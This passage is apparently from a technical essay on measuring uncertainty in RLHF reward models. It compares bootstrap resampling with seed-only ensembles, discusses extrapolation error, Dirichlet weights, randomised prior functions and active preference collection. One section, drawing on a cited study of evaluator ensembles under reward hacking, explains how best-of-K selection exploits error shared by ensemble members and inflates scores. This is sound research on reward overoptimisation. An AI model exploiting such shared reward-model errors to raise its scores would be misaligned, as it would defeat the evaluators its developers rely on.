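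Preference datasets are small compared with the trillions of tokens used in pretraining, although a pretrained model needs fewer pairs to learn what people prefer. After preprocessing, the four multi-annotator datasets in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) contain about 8,000 to 40,000 comparisons, and the three training sets in *RewardUQ* contain 62,000 to 273,000. In theory, data-sampling variance should shrink like 1/n, but Sluijterman and colleagues observed something closer to 1/√n in their small networks. At that rate, a hundred times more data reduces the variance only tenfold.

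The argument is weaker for labels from AI models. In *TaP*, AI annotators agreed more than 90% of the time, which implies a label variance below 0.05. This leaves less noise for resampling to measure, but the annotators may share biases that resampling would not reveal. The argument is also weaker for very large datasets. The Skywork reward models that *RewardUQ* used as starting points had been trained on about 26 million pairs.

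### Weights that keep every pair

Dirichlet weights are attractive because the ordinary bootstrap gives poor results, and these weights perturb the data without dropping any pair. Jain and Bates chose them for this reason, hypothesising that a network captures the training data better if it sees every example. *Neural Bootstrapper* (Shin, Cho and colleagues, 2020) also uses them to avoid omitting observations.

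The first-order theory predicts the same spread for Dirichlet and multinomial weights, so any advantage of one over the other must come from effects it omits, such as the systematic errors of a network that was never trained on certain examples.

Neither paper tests this directly. Jain and Bates used Dirichlet weights in all their bootstrap experiments. Shin and colleagues report that on rotated handwritten digits, averaging 25 predictions from their method gave a test error of 14.45%, compared with 18.57% for a traditional bootstrap. But their method changes much more than the weights. It trains a single network, divides the training examples into blocks, and gives each block one weight, which multiplies both the block's losses and one of the network's final features. The network learns how its predictions should change with the weights, so new random weights produce new predictions without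 retraining. Any of these changes could explain the lower error.

The preference for Dirichlet weights rests only on a plausible argument until someone directly compares the accuracy and coverage of the two kinds of weight on reward models.

### Resampling only the head

A resampled ensemble takes as much compute as an ensemble of models trained separately with different seeds. Either way, ten reward models need ten training runs, and using them means running ten large networks. The objection that this takes too much compute therefore applies to full ensembles in general. Designs that share most of the network between members need less.

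A developer can train a resampled ensemble with the least compute by freezing the language model and training only small scoring heads. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) did this with a two-billion-parameter model, and the heads had 20,480 trainable parameters in total. Because the language model never changes, a developer can run it once over the data and store its outputs. For 77,000 response pairs and 4,096 features per response, that takes about 1.3 gigabytes at 16-bit precision. Each head then trains on the stored outputs, so training even 100 heads on resampled data is practical. With 100 heads, the variance estimate has a relative standard error of 14%.

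Resampling is especially useful here because changing the random seed adds little variation between heads. A linear head with an ordinary L2 penalty has a single best solution, so heads fully trained on the same data agree whatever their starting values. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) and *RewardUQ* train all their heads on the same sampled pairs and keep them diverse by penalising each head for moving away from its own random starting point. In linear regression, this penalty is the pull towards random prior draws that Dwaracherla and colleagues analysed, so the spread would have the squared shape described above. Giving each head its own resampling weights would add the missing term. These reward models use a log-loss and often nonlinear heads, so the result applies only approximately.

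Head-only resampling measures how much the choice of pairs affects the way a reward model combines existing features, but not how different data would have changed the features themselves. This matters because *RewardUQ* found that frozen-backbone methods work much better when the backbone has already been trained as a reward model. Every head then shares the effects of chance patterns in that earlier preference data.

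Training the backbone together with the heads doesn't solve the problem. *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a linear-layer ensemble whose members share one trainable backbone, and warns that this may considerably limit diversity. *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar design with three heads and reports performance close to that of three separate reward models. Neither design resamples the data for each head. If each head had its own resampling weights, the shared backbone would respond roughly to their average. With ten heads and τ² = 1, that average has a variance of only 0.1, so the backbone would learn from almost unperturbed data.

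A compromise is to give each member a LoRA adapter, a small set of trainable parameters that modifies the layers of a shared model. Resampling can then change each member's features as well as its head. Let M, L and A be the numbers of parameters in the backbone, a head and an adapter. An ensemble of k separate models has k(M + L) parameters, while k adapters with heads on a shared backbone have M + kL + kA. This mainly saves memory, because each adapter still needs its own pass through the network during training. Zhang and colleagues also found that adapters alone worked badly on a backbone with no reward training, so they first trained the backbone on one preference dataset and then the adapters on another. If only the second dataset were resampled, chance patterns in the first would still affect every member.

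Influence functions can approximate each resampled model without retraining. Jain and Bates tried this on a small digit classifier, reweighting only its last two layers. The resulting uncertainties correlated with those from Monte Carlo dropout but were about ten times smaller. Jain and Bates suspect they were smaller because the approximation starts from one trained network and therefore contains no seed variance.

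## The case for varying only the random seed

If developers train a reward model ten times on the same preference pairs, changing only the random seed, the ten models will disagree about new responses. The case for varying only the seed is that this disagreement already makes up most of a reward model's variance, so resampling the pairs adds little more. Resampling also makes each model less accurate. Varying only the seed is simpler too, because developers don't need resampling weights or variance corrections and don't have to choose whether to resample pairs, prompts or annotators.

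### Why deep ensembles dropped the bootstrap

In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) trained several networks (five by default) on the full dataset and averaged their predicted probabilities. The networks differed only in their random starting values and the order of the data. Random forests, by contrast, traditionally use bagging, which trains each member on its own bootstrap sample.

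Lakshminarayanan et al. started from Breiman's work on random forests, which showed that a forest's error depends on how accurate the individual trees are and how strongly they correlate. A good source of randomness therefore makes ensemble members differ without making them much worse. Bagging suits models that have a single best fit, because without resampling every member would be identical. Neural networks have many local optima, so different starting values already lead to different solutions, and bagging would leave each member with only about 63% of the distinct training examples. In their experiments, bagging made performance worse.

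The first-order theory predicts some loss even without the missing examples. In the earlier example of five members, where the data-sampling variance and the seed variance are both 0.04, resampling with τ² = 1 raises the variance of the average from 0.048 to 0.056. Resampling lowers the correlation between members only by adding noise to each one, and it leaves the error they share unchanged. (Bagging can still help decision trees, because a small change in the data can change a whole branch, and a first-order formula doesn't describe that.)

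A loss of accuracy therefore doesn't show that resampling measures uncertainty badly. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues also scored the predicted probabilities, using log-loss and the Brier score (the squared error of a probability). But both scores evaluate each input separately, so they barely test whether the spread between ensemble members is the right size.

Nixon, Lakshminarayanan and Tran (2020), in *Why Are Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles Not Better?*, tested whether the examples missing from each resample explained the bootstrap's weak results. They adjusted for the percentage of distinct examples and still found no benefit over simpler baselines. This makes it less likely that resampling would improve predictions if it kept every example, as Dirichlet weights do. Nixon and colleagues also questioned whether randomising the data is a useful source of uncertainty in deep learning at all.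 Dwaracherla and colleagues object that these tests used small ensembles, nearly noise-free labels and scores computed on one input at a time, conditions in which resampling helps little.

### Masks in Bootstrapped DQN

Researchers in reinforcement learning also tried resampling and mostly gave it up. Bootstrapped DQN, introduced by Osband and colleagues in 2016, trains an ensemble of networks to estimate the value of each action in a game. One randomly chosen member plays each episode, and all members learn from the shared record of play. To imitate the bootstrap, the algorithm can give each member a random mask that hides some of the recorded moves. On Atari games, Osband and colleagues found that masks made hardly any difference, and they trained every member on all the recorded moves.

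Lin, D'Oro and colleagues (2024) used that setup in the main experiments of *The Curse of Diversity in Ensemble-Based Exploration* and tested masks separately. When each member kept a given move with probability 0.75, performance fell on the Atari games they tried. This seems to count against resampling, because the perturbation is mild, with τ² = 1/3 and an effective sample size of three quarters of the data.

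Lin and colleagues suggest three possible causes and say they can't separate them. Each member has fewer moves to learn from, its training batches shrink from 32 moves to about 24 on average, and masks make members more diverse. Diversity is a particular problem in this algorithm because each of the ten members generates only a tenth of the data and has to learn from the others' play for the rest. In most of the 55 games they studied, this left individual members worse than an agent trained alone, even without masks. Members of a reward-model ensemble don't generate their own training data, so the third cause would not apply to them. The experiment also measured game scores, not the accuracy of any uncertainty estimate, so it is fairly weak evidence about reward models.

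### Separating seeds from data

Jain and Bates provide stronger evidence because they measured how much uncertainty each source contributes. Their measure is the mutual information between the label and the model's parameters. In practice, this is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions:

I = H(average of p) − average of H(p).

With two outcomes, H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p). If every network predicts 0.5, the entropy of the mean prediction and the mean entropy of the individual predictions are both 0.69, so their difference, I, is zero. If half predict 0.9 and half predict 0.1, the entropy of the mean prediction is still 0.69 but the mean entropy falls to 0.33, so I is about 0.37.

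When the disagreement is small, I is approximately Var(p)/(2p(1 − p)). For a reward model this equals p(1 − p)Var(Δ)/2, where Δ is the score difference. The ratio of two uncertainties at the same input is therefore about the ratio of their variances. In the example with 70 wins in 100 comparisons, the data-sampling part is 0.21 × 0.048/2, or about 0.005.

Their procedure has four steps.

1. Train B networks on the original data with different seeds. This is an ordinary deep ensemble.
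2. Draw B sets of Dirichlet weights, and train B networks with different seeds on each set.
3. Average the predictions of the networks that share a set of weights. The disagreement among these B averages is the resampling term.
4. Measure the disagreement among networks that share a set of weights, and average it over the sets. This is the seed term.

The resampling and seed terms add up exactly to the bootstrap estimate of total uncertainty. With B = 10, the procedure takes 110 networks.

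Jain and Bates applied it to four tasks. They trained image classifiers from scratch on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes. They trained a small network on features that a frozen image model extracted from 900 photographs of skin lesions. They also fine-tuned TinyBERT, a language model with 14.5 million parameters, to sort 120,000 news articles into four topics. They used B = 4 for ImageNet and B = 10 for the other tasks. For each task, they plotted the resampling term against the seed term across test inputs and fitted a line through the origin.

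| Task | Resampling term relative to seed term | After subtracting 1/B | Deep ensemble relative to seed term | One member's accuracy, original data | One member's accuracy, reweighted data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.94 | 83% | 80% |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.91 | 55% | 51% |
| Skin lesions | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.83 | 0.81 (AUC) | 0.79 (AUC) |
| News topics | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.88 | 94% | 93% |

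(AUC is the probability that the network ranks a random malignant lesion above a random benign one.)

The seed term was larger on every task. An ordinary deep ensemble reproduced 83% to 94% of it and ranked test inputs in much the same order, with rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.96. A developer could therefore capture most of the estimated uncertainty with ten networks instead of 110.

The slopes probably overstate the contribution of the data. Averaging over B seeds leaves 1/B of the seed variance in each average, and the slope includes this remainder as if resampling had caused it. Subtracting 1/B from the slope roughly corrects for this and halves the figures for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Dirichlet weights also reduced accuracy by up to four percentage points, although they drop no examples. Averaging over seeds recovered most of the loss on CIFAR-10, where ensembles scored 89% on the original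 data and 88% on reweighted data. On ImageNet, the gap remained at four points.

Jain and Bates's influence-function estimate was far smaller than the dropout estimate, which fits this pattern because the influence-function estimate contains no seed variance. On CIFAR-10, they also got consistently lower estimates from datamodels, which predict a network's output from the weights on its training examples, than from dropout. But dropout doesn't measure seed variance, so these gaps don't show how large seed variance is compared with data-sampling variance.

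The news task is the closest of the four to reward modelling, since its classifiers are pretrained language models with a new linear layer, fine-tuned for three epochs. But news topics are much less ambiguous than preferences. The classifiers matched 94% of the labels, while human annotators often disagree on a fifth or more of preference pairs. Noisier labels should increase data-sampling variance, though they may increase seed variance too. If any of the networks came close to fitting every training label, the Dirichlet weights could also have lost some of their effect, which would make the resampling term too small.

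### Checking against new datasets

Jiménez and colleagues avoided this last problem by generating new datasets instead of reweighting one. In their synthetic regression problem, the true curve oscillates rapidly on the left, where noise is low, and is smooth on the right, where noise is high. They compared the variance of a ten-member deep ensemble with the variance across all their datasets and seeds. The ensemble's variance was too small, as expected when every member has the same data.

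Bootstrap ensembles also underestimated the variance on both synthetic and real data, so resampling doesn't fully recover what deep ensembles miss. On the left side of the synthetic problem, regularisation had kept the networks from learning the oscillations. The members fitted the same wrong curve and modelled their errors as noise in the data, so the ensemble variance was small where the predictions were poor. Jiménez and colleagues recommend treating such estimates as lower bounds.

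Jain and Bates cite an earlier version of this work as further evidence that seed variance is often larger than data-sampling variance. The two positions are compatible because a deep ensemble can capture most of the variance and still miss an important part.

For real data, Jiménez and colleagues approximate new datasets by splitting the existing one into non-overlapping parts. A reward-model developer with 100,000 preference pairs could train several seeds on each of five sets of 20,000. The variance between sets, minus the variance due to seeds, would estimate the data-sampling variance for a model trained on 20,000 pairs. Dividing by five would give a rough estimate for the full dataset, assuming the variance is inversely proportional to the number of pairs. With only five sets, the estimate would be imprecise, but it would not depend on resampling weights.

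### Ten heads trained on the same pairs

The most direct evidence that reward models disagree across seeds is the ten-head experiment. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* reported in 2025 that the heads' scores for the same response varied widely, although all had trained on the same pairs. Banerjee and colleagues later published the averages, including for difficult chat questions and safety questions.

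| RewardBench category | Mean variance of the preferred response's score | Mean variance of the score difference | Median variance of the score difference | Approximate share due to offsets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 4.22 | 2.37 | 1.38 | 72% |
| Difficult chat | 4.95 | 0.80 | 0.24 | 92% |
| Safety | 5.56 | 1.56 | 0.85 | 86% |
| Reasoning | 4.71 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 99% |

The last column estimates the share of the variance in a single score that comes from an offset that raises or lowers both responses together. If the two responses' scores have the same variance V, and a share q of it comes from a common offset, the variance of their difference is 2V(1 − q). For chat questions, 2.37 = 2 × 4.22 × (1 − q), so q is about 0.72. Across the column, these arbitrary offsets account for between 72% and 99% of the apparent disagreement, so the 2025 paper was right that they don't explain all of the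 spread.

Differences in scale may account for part of the rest. If one head scores three responses 1, 2 and 3 and another scores them 2, 4 and 6, the second head's score differences are twice as large, but both heads rank the responses identically. Scale affects predicted probabilities, since a larger gap implies a more confident preference, but it doesn't matter when a developer only keeps the highest-scoring response. Comparing the members' rankings, or dividing each member's score differences by their typical size, would separate scale from disagreement about which response is better.

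The training procedure is another reason for caution. Banerjee and colleagues first trained the language model with one head, then froze the language model, added nine more heads and trained all ten for 2,060 steps. The learning rate was 0.00001 and declined over the run. Their optimiser, AdamW, usually moves a parameter by no more than about the learning rate at each step, so a weight could move by only about 0.01 in total. A common default for a layer with 2,048 inputs draws starting weights between −0.022 and 0.022. If the heads' weights started in a similar range, much of the heads' disagreement could be left over from those starting values, and longer training might have reduced it.

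Sharing one frozen language model has the opposite effect, because separately trained networks would disagree more, especially if they also differed in pretraining. We therefore can't tell from the ten heads how large seed variance would be in an ensemble of full reward models. We also can't conclude that resampling would add little, since the experiment had no resampled ensemble for comparison. Banerjee and colleagues wanted to isolate variation that does not come from the data, and then used ensemble variance in training language models.

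### Averaging removes only the seed variance

Jain and Bates suggest that a larger ensemble may reduce uncertainty more than additional data would. Their own measurements limit this advice, because averaging reduces seed variance but not data-sampling variance.

For a single model, ignoring data-sampling variance does little harm. Based on the corrected resampling figures and the deep-ensemble figures in the table above, a seed-only estimate of the standard deviation would be about 5% too small on CIFAR-10 and 20% too small on skin lesions. These shortfalls would be hard to detect with a ten-member ensemble, because a standard deviation estimated from ten members has a relative standard error of about 24%.

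The omission matters more if a developer uses the average score of ten ensemble members. Averaging divides the seed variance by ten, and data-sampling variance makes up most of what remains.

| Task | Share of the ten-member average's variance that comes from the data | Seed-only standard error as a share of the correct one | Members at which the two parts are equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 54% | 68% | 8.5 |
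| ImageNet | 73% | 52% | 3.6 |
| Skin lesions | 84% | 39% | 1.8 |
| News topics | 78% | 46% | 2.8 |

On the news task, data-sampling variance is already the larger part of the total variance with three members. Going from ten members to a hundred would cut the total by about a fifth. Doubling the number of articles would cut it by more than a third, assuming data-sampling variance shrinks in proportion to 1/n and seed variance stays the same.

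These figures assume that the developer divides the variance between members by the number of members, as is usual when calculating the standard error of an average. Many methods that penalise uncertain rewards use the undivided variance instead. On all four tasks, this would overstate the variance of a ten-member average, even though it leaves out the variance due to the data. Such a penalty could still work if seeds and data made rewards uncertain for the same responses. The high rank correlations that Jain and Bates report don't establish this, because they compare a deep ensemble with the seed term, not the resampling term.

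The loss of accuracy from resampling is easier to avoid. A developer can take scores from an ensemble trained on all the pairs and train a second, resampled ensemble only to estimate data-sampling variance. This roughly doubles the training compute for full reward models but adds little compute when the members are small heads on one frozen language model.

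## Why agreement between members does not rule out extrapolation error

Resampling the data and changing the seed both measure how much a reward model's scores vary, and both start from the same preference pairs. A third position is that a reward model's largest errors may not appear as variation. If developers never collected comparisons of a certain kind of response, reweighting the existing pairs cannot supply the missing labels. Ensemble members may still disagree about unfamiliar responses, because each extrapolates from its own fit, but they may also all extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

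### Three linear reward models

Reward models with one or two parameters can show when this happens. Suppose the score is a slope times the response's length in hundreds of words. All 100 training pairs compare a 300-word response with a 200-word one, and judges preferred the longer response in 70 of them. The fitted gap is 0.85 with a standard deviation of 0.22, as in the earlier example. Since the two lengths differ by 100 words, the slope per hundred words has the same value and standard deviation.

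If the true reward is a straight line, the bootstrap works well far from the data. The predicted difference between an 800-word response and a 300-word one is five times the slope, or 4.24. Its standard deviation is also five times the slope's, at 1.09, so the variance grows by a factor of 25, from 0.048 to 1.19. The resampled members' slopes have a standard deviation of 0.22, so the ensemble variance grows by the same factor.

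Now suppose that judges like extra length up to 300 words and are indifferent beyond that. The training pairs are unchanged, so the ensemble is too. Its 95% interval for the difference between 800 and 300 words still runs from 2.1 to 6.4, but the true difference is zero. With 10,000 pairs and the same win rate, the members agree ten times more closely, with an interval from 4.02 to 4.45, but the error is as large as before.

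A straight-line model would be wrong even if the data included long responses. Suppose half the pairs compared a 900-word response with an 800-word one, and judges split evenly on them. The longer response would win 60% of the time overall, and the fitted slope would be about 0.41, which is too low for short responses and too high for long ones. Every resampled model would still be a straight line. A developer could find this error by checking the two groups separately, because the model predicts 60% for both while the actual rates are 70% for short pairs and 50% for long ones. No check on the data can find the error if the long pairs are missing.

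In the last case, the model has a second feature, which is 1 if a response cites a source that does not exist and 0 otherwise. Suppose no response in the training data does this. The gradient for the feature's coefficient is proportional to the difference in the feature between the two responses. This difference is zero in every pair, so gradient descent leaves the coefficient at its starting value, whatever the resampling weights. If all members start at zero, they agree exactly and give no penalty for an invented source, even if judges would deduct 3 points for it. If each member instead starts at a random value between −0.022 and 0.022, a common default, the coefficients have a standard deviation of about 0.013. Training on a million more pairs of this kind would not change that. An L2 penalty would reduce the standard deviation by pulling every coefficient towards zero.

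Leftover starting values also caused the offsets between the ten heads that Banerjee and colleagues trained. Those large disagreements were meaningless, and so is the near-agreement that leftover starting values produce between members here.

Real reward models are not linear, and few features are completely absent from their training data. But if only three pairs in 100,000 involve a feature, a single training pass may barely change its coefficient.

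Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found the same pattern in small neural networks. They trained the networks on eleven evenly spaced inputs from −1 to 1, with a target of 5 at the last input and 0 at the others. Networks that differed only in their starting values fitted all the points and gave almost the same predictions everywhere, even far outside that range. In a bootstrapped ensemble, predictions varied widely for large positive inputs, presumably because about 35% of resamples leave out the only nonzero target. They barely varied for large negative inputs, because every resample contains only zeros on that side.

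### Shared error and disagreement

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, describe the problem geometrically. Suppose J members score a response. On a common scale, member j's score is

rⱼ = q + bⱼ + eⱼ,

where q is the response's true quality, bⱼ is an offset that is the same for every response to the prompt, and eⱼ is an error that varies from response to response and averages zero over the candidate responses.

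If two members have errors of 5 and 3, their error vector (5, 3) is the sum of a mean error, (4, 4), and a disagreement, (1, −1). The mean error raises the ensemble's average score by 4, while the disagreement cancels in the average. These two parts are perpendicular, and either can change without affecting the other. For example, errors of 101 and 99 would produce the same disagreement but raise the average score by 100.

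If every member's error has variance σ² and the average correlation between two members' errors is ρ, then

variance of the mean error = σ² [1 + (J − 1)ρ] / J,

expected disagreement = σ² (J − 1)(1 − ρ) / J.

Disagreement here is the average squared distance from the members' mean score, and the second formula assumes that all members have the same offset. The two quantities add up to σ². For errors of a given size, a higher correlation therefore reduces the disagreement, which a developer can see, and increases the error in the mean by the same amount. The table gives the values for ten members with σ² = 1. It also gives an upper bound, explained below, on how much selection inflates the winning score.

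| Correlation ρ | Variance of mean error | Expected disagreement | Effective number of members | Bound, best of 16 | Bound, best of 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 10 | 0.74 | 1.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 1.8 | 1.75 | 2.47 |
| 0.9 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 1.1 | 2.25 | 3.18 |

If the correlation between members' errors is 0.9, the variance between members is a tenth of what it would be if their errors were independent, but the variance of their mean error is nine times as large.

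An ensemble of J members whose errors have correlation ρ is equivalent to J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ) independent members. This effective number of members follows the same formula as the design effect for grouped preference pairs, with members in place of pairs. Effective sample size, by contrast, counts preference pairs and describes a single member. A bootstrap member trained on 10,000 pairs with τ² = 1 has an effective sample size of 5,000, however similar the other members are. Half its chance error comes from the original sample, which all members share, and half from its own weights. Ignoring seed variance, two members' errors have a correlation of 0.5, so ten members are equivalent to 1.8 independent ones, and no number of members is equivalent to more than 2. Any shared bias lowers the effective number further but leaves the effective sample size at 5,000.

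Using different models doesn't necessarily help much. In one of Afrin and Shihab's tests, four separately developed judge models were worth about 1.5 independent ones. That figure may be too low, because Afrin and Shihab had to measure the errors against another model's imperfect ratings.

The members' scores alone cannot reveal the error they share. Each score is the sum of the response's true quality and the member's error. If we add any function of the response that averages zero over the candidates to the true quality and subtract it from every member's error, all the scores stay the same, and so does every statistic computed from them. In the length example, judges might value an 800-word response 4.24 points more than a 300-word one, or they might be indifferent and every member might overrate the longer response by 4.24 points relative to the shorter one. Both possibilities produce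 identical scores, and only evidence from outside the ensemble can distinguish them.

### Picking the best of K responses

Shared error does more damage when developers select for high scores. Suppose they sample K responses and keep the one with the highest average score across the ensemble. The winner tends to be a response whose error happens to be large and positive. Afrin and Shihab bound this effect, assuming that the errors have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's. Let z₁, …, z_K be the ensemble's mean errors on the K responses, and let v be their variance (strictly, a variance-like constant that controls the tails). For any positive λ,

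E[max z] ≤ (1/λ) log Σ E[exp(λzₖ)] ≤ (log K)/λ + λv/2.

Setting λ = √(2 log K / v) minimizes the right-hand side and gives E[max z] ≤ √(2v log K). The winner's error can't exceed the largest of the K errors, so apart from the prompt's constant offset, its score overstates its quality by at most √(2v log K) on average. The expected loss in quality compared with the best of the K responses is at most twice that.

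The bound grows slowly with the number of responses K, increasing by a factor of only √2 when K goes from 16 to 256. The correlation ρ between members matters more. At K = 16, the bound for ρ = 0.9 is three times the bound for independent members. Adding members hardly helps once ρ is substantial. With ρ = 0.5, using a hundred members lowers v only from 0.55 to about 0.505.

These are upper limits, and the actual inflation is usually smaller. Afrin and Shihab simulated 120 combinations of ensemble size, correlation and K, with 50,000 prompts each, and the inflation never exceeded 56% of the limit. In a test on grade-school maths problems, selecting answers by the average of five judge models gave a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than using a single judge (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). Even so, the five-judge average led to a correct answer on only 10% of prompts, although about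 37% had at least one among their 32 candidates. The small language model that wrote the answers solved only 3% of the problems on average, so the test provides little evidence about stronger models.

The bound's main weakness for extrapolation is that v describes a particular distribution of candidates. A developer who estimates v on ordinary responses and then selects among unusual ones doesn't know the relevant v. Training a language model against the scores continually changes the distribution, so the bound holds only if the same v still applies to the errors after every change.

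### Adding artificial data

*Bootstrapped Thompson Sampling and Deep Exploration* (Osband and Van Roy, 2015) proposes a remedy in which invented observations are mixed into the data before resampling. Its example is a choice between two slot machines. One always pays 0.01, while the other pays 1 with probability 2% and otherwise nothing, so it pays twice as much on average. A program tries each machine once, then resamples its record of payouts before every later choice and plays the machine that looks better in the resampled data.

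The better machine has a 98% chance of paying nothing on its trial. If that happens, every resample contains only a zero for that machine, and the program never plays it again. When Osband and Van Roy added one artificial payout per machine, drawn at random between 0 and 1, before each choice, the program went back to exploring. The choice between the nonparametric and Bayesian bootstraps made little difference.

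For wins and losses, the method has an exact Bayesian interpretation. Adding *a* artificial wins and *b* artificial losses, then applying the Bayesian bootstrap, gives draws from the posterior under a Beta(*a*, *b*) prior. The ensemble then shows uncertainty even for the earlier response that won all 100 of its comparisons, where ordinary resampling showed none. With one artificial win and one artificial loss, 95% of ensemble members would put the true win rate above 97%. With ten of each, 95% would put it above only 87%. Both are valid Bayesian posteriors, and the difference between them comes entirely from the number of artificial comparisons added.

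Artificial data can address extrapolation only if it covers the unfamiliar responses. To make members disagree about invented sources, a developer could add pairs in which only one response invents a source, and label that response as better in half of them. With M such pairs, the coefficient for invented sources would have a standard deviation of about 2/√M across members, which is 0.5 for 16 pairs and 0.2 for 100. A true coefficient of −3 would be far outside either spread. The developer would also have to anticipate that responses might invent sources, and could then collect real comparisons instead.

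### Adding a random prior function

Osband and colleagues introduced randomised prior functions, which make ensemble members disagree without requiring anyone to list the gaps in the data. Each member is the sum of two networks.

1. Draw a network pₖ with random parameters and never train it.
2. Resample the data, or add noise to the targets.
3. Train a second network fₖ so that the sum fₖ + s·pₖ fits the resampled data, where s is a scale that the designer chooses.
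4. Use the sum as the member's score.

Where data is plentiful, training makes fₖ cancel whatever pₖ adds, so the members agree. Where data is scarce, training does not make fₖ cancel pₖ, and the members' predictions differ because their random networks differ. In linear regression, combining a prior function with noisy targets gives the exact Bayesian posterior described earlier if the noise and the prior have the right variances.

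Osband and colleagues ran their experiments in reinforcement learning, where disagreement between members leads a program to try actions whose value is uncertain. In one game, the program had to make up to 60 correct moves in a row, each with a small negative reward, before receiving any positive reward. Bootstrapped ensembles without prior functions failed on the larger versions, and only ensembles with prior functions kept learning as the game grew. Pulling each member's parameters towards their random starting values gave little or no benefit, although in linear regression it has the same effect as adding a prior function. Osband and colleagues suggest that a penalty on a large network's parameters may do little to constrain its output.

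In the linear reward models, adding a prior function still leaves the trainable coefficient for invented sources without a gradient, so the members' coefficients vary as much as the designer made the prior functions vary. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the true value of −3 is six standard deviations from the average, and with a standard deviation of 3 it is one.

For length, a straight-line prior function has no effect, because the training pairs determine the overall slope and the trainable part cancels the prior function's slope. The prior function needs a random bend beyond 300 words. If the change in slope at the bend has a standard deviation of 0.85, the members' predictions for 800 words against 300 have a standard deviation of about 4.4, and the true difference of zero is one standard deviation from their average of 4.24. If the change in slope has a standard deviation of only 0.1,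 the predictions have a standard deviation of 1.2, and zero is 3.5 standard deviations from the same average. A prior function can therefore widen the interval around the wrong average without correcting the average itself.

The data can't determine the right scale either, because the bend has no effect below 300 words and ordinary held-out pairs fit equally well whatever its size. Osband and colleagues chose the scale by trying several values and comparing the rewards the program earned. On a task of swinging up and balancing a pole, the program ended up doing nothing when the scale was small, while the effect of a large scale took longer to wear off. Dwaracherla and colleagues, in their study of prior functions and bootstrapping, tried scales of 1, 3, 10 and 30 on their image-classification problems and kept the best one for each training-set size.

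Tuning the scale in this way requires labels for responses unlike the training data, and a reward-model developer could also add those labels to the training set. Using a few hundred of them to set the scale might still be worthwhile if one scale suited many kinds of unfamiliar response, but there is no guarantee that it would.

### A hundred prior networks

The largest use of this design so far is in choosing which comparisons to collect. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) trained a nine-billion-parameter language model while continually collecting new preferences and updating its reward model, as described in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*. The reward model has one main scoring head and an ensemble of 100 members, each of which adds the output of a small, fixed random network to that of a larger trainable one. The main head and the ensemble members all take the same internal representation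 from a shared language model as input, and only the main head's training can change that representation. The uncertainty components add less than 5% to the number of parameters.

For each prompt, the language model writes 16 responses, which make 120 pairs. Each ensemble member estimates the probability that the judge would choose the first response in a pair, and the algorithm requests a label for the pair whose estimates have the highest variance. One prompt asked whether a comment about drinking water was positive or negative. The lowest-variance pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the highest-variance pair was "positive" and "Neutral."

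With fewer than 20,000 labels, the method matched a conventional procedure that used 200,000. Asghari and colleagues extrapolate that one million labels would match a billion conventional ones. The labels came from a larger reward model trained on human preferences, so the experiment tests how fast one model can learn another's judgements. Part of the tenfold gain comes from updating the language model throughout data collection, which helped substantially even without the ensemble. The members all train on the same labels with the same loss, so their disagreement comes from the random networks and starting values, not from resampling. Asghari and colleagues measured how often the simulated judge preferred the trained model's responses, which does not show whether the variance was the right size.

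The variance may not need to be the right size when it is used to choose which comparisons judges see, so an arbitrary scale is much less of a problem there than in an interval that somebody intends to rely on. In the length example, all the members of an ordinary bootstrap ensemble give the 800-word response a nearly certain win over the 300-word one. The variance of their choice probabilities is about 0.001, compared with 0.002 for a pair like those in the training data. The algorithm would therefore select the familiar pair, and it would never collect the answers showing that judges are indifferent to the extra length. With a random bend of standard deviation 0.85, about one member in six would score the shorter response higher. The algorithm would then probably select the length pair, and the judges' answers would start to correct the error.

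Other results suggest that pairs with high uncertainty are not always the best to label. *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study from the same group, compared ways of choosing pairs while keeping the language model fixed. The best method drew two ensemble members at random and paired the response each one scored highest. It beat choosing the pair with the highest variance, because that method can use labels on responses already known to be poor.

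*ActiveUltraFeedback* reached a similar conclusion in 2026 with heads that a penalty keeps close to their random starting values. The designers also chose the strength of that penalty, which they made decay during data collection. For each prompt, 30 language models wrote responses, and the ensemble was used to choose two for a judge model to compare. Language models fine-tuned on the most uncertain pairs gained 0.016 on average across four benchmarks, while those trained on random pairs gained 0.046. The ensemble was far more useful for finding pairs with a large gap in quality. One method drew a plausible score for each response from its uncertainty range and paired a response with a high draw and one with a low draw, and models trained on those pairs gained 0.127.

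However, uncertainty estimates may not explain much of that gain. Having the judge rate all 30 responses and pairing the best with the worst gained 0.111 without an ensemble. The ensemble's advantage was needing ratings for only two responses per prompt.

### Measuring quality from outside

The remaining remedy is to compare the ensemble's scores with a separate measurement of quality, such as new human labels, an answer key or a model from another developer. This supplies the information that Afrin and Shihab prove is missing, but the measurement has its own errors. If a developer calculates each member's error by subtracting an outside rating from its score, any noise in the rating changes every member's error by the same amount and looks exactly like shared error. If the ensemble's mean error has a variance of 0.55 and the rating's noise has a variance of 0.5, the mean error appears to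 have a variance of 1.05, while the disagreement between members is unchanged.

Two outside ratings with unrelated errors solve this problem. The developer calculates the ensemble's mean error once with each rating and takes the covariance of the two results. The rating errors drop out of the covariance, leaving the variance of the true error. In Afrin and Shihab's simulations, the estimate stayed within 0.002 of the true value of 0.625 at every noise level.

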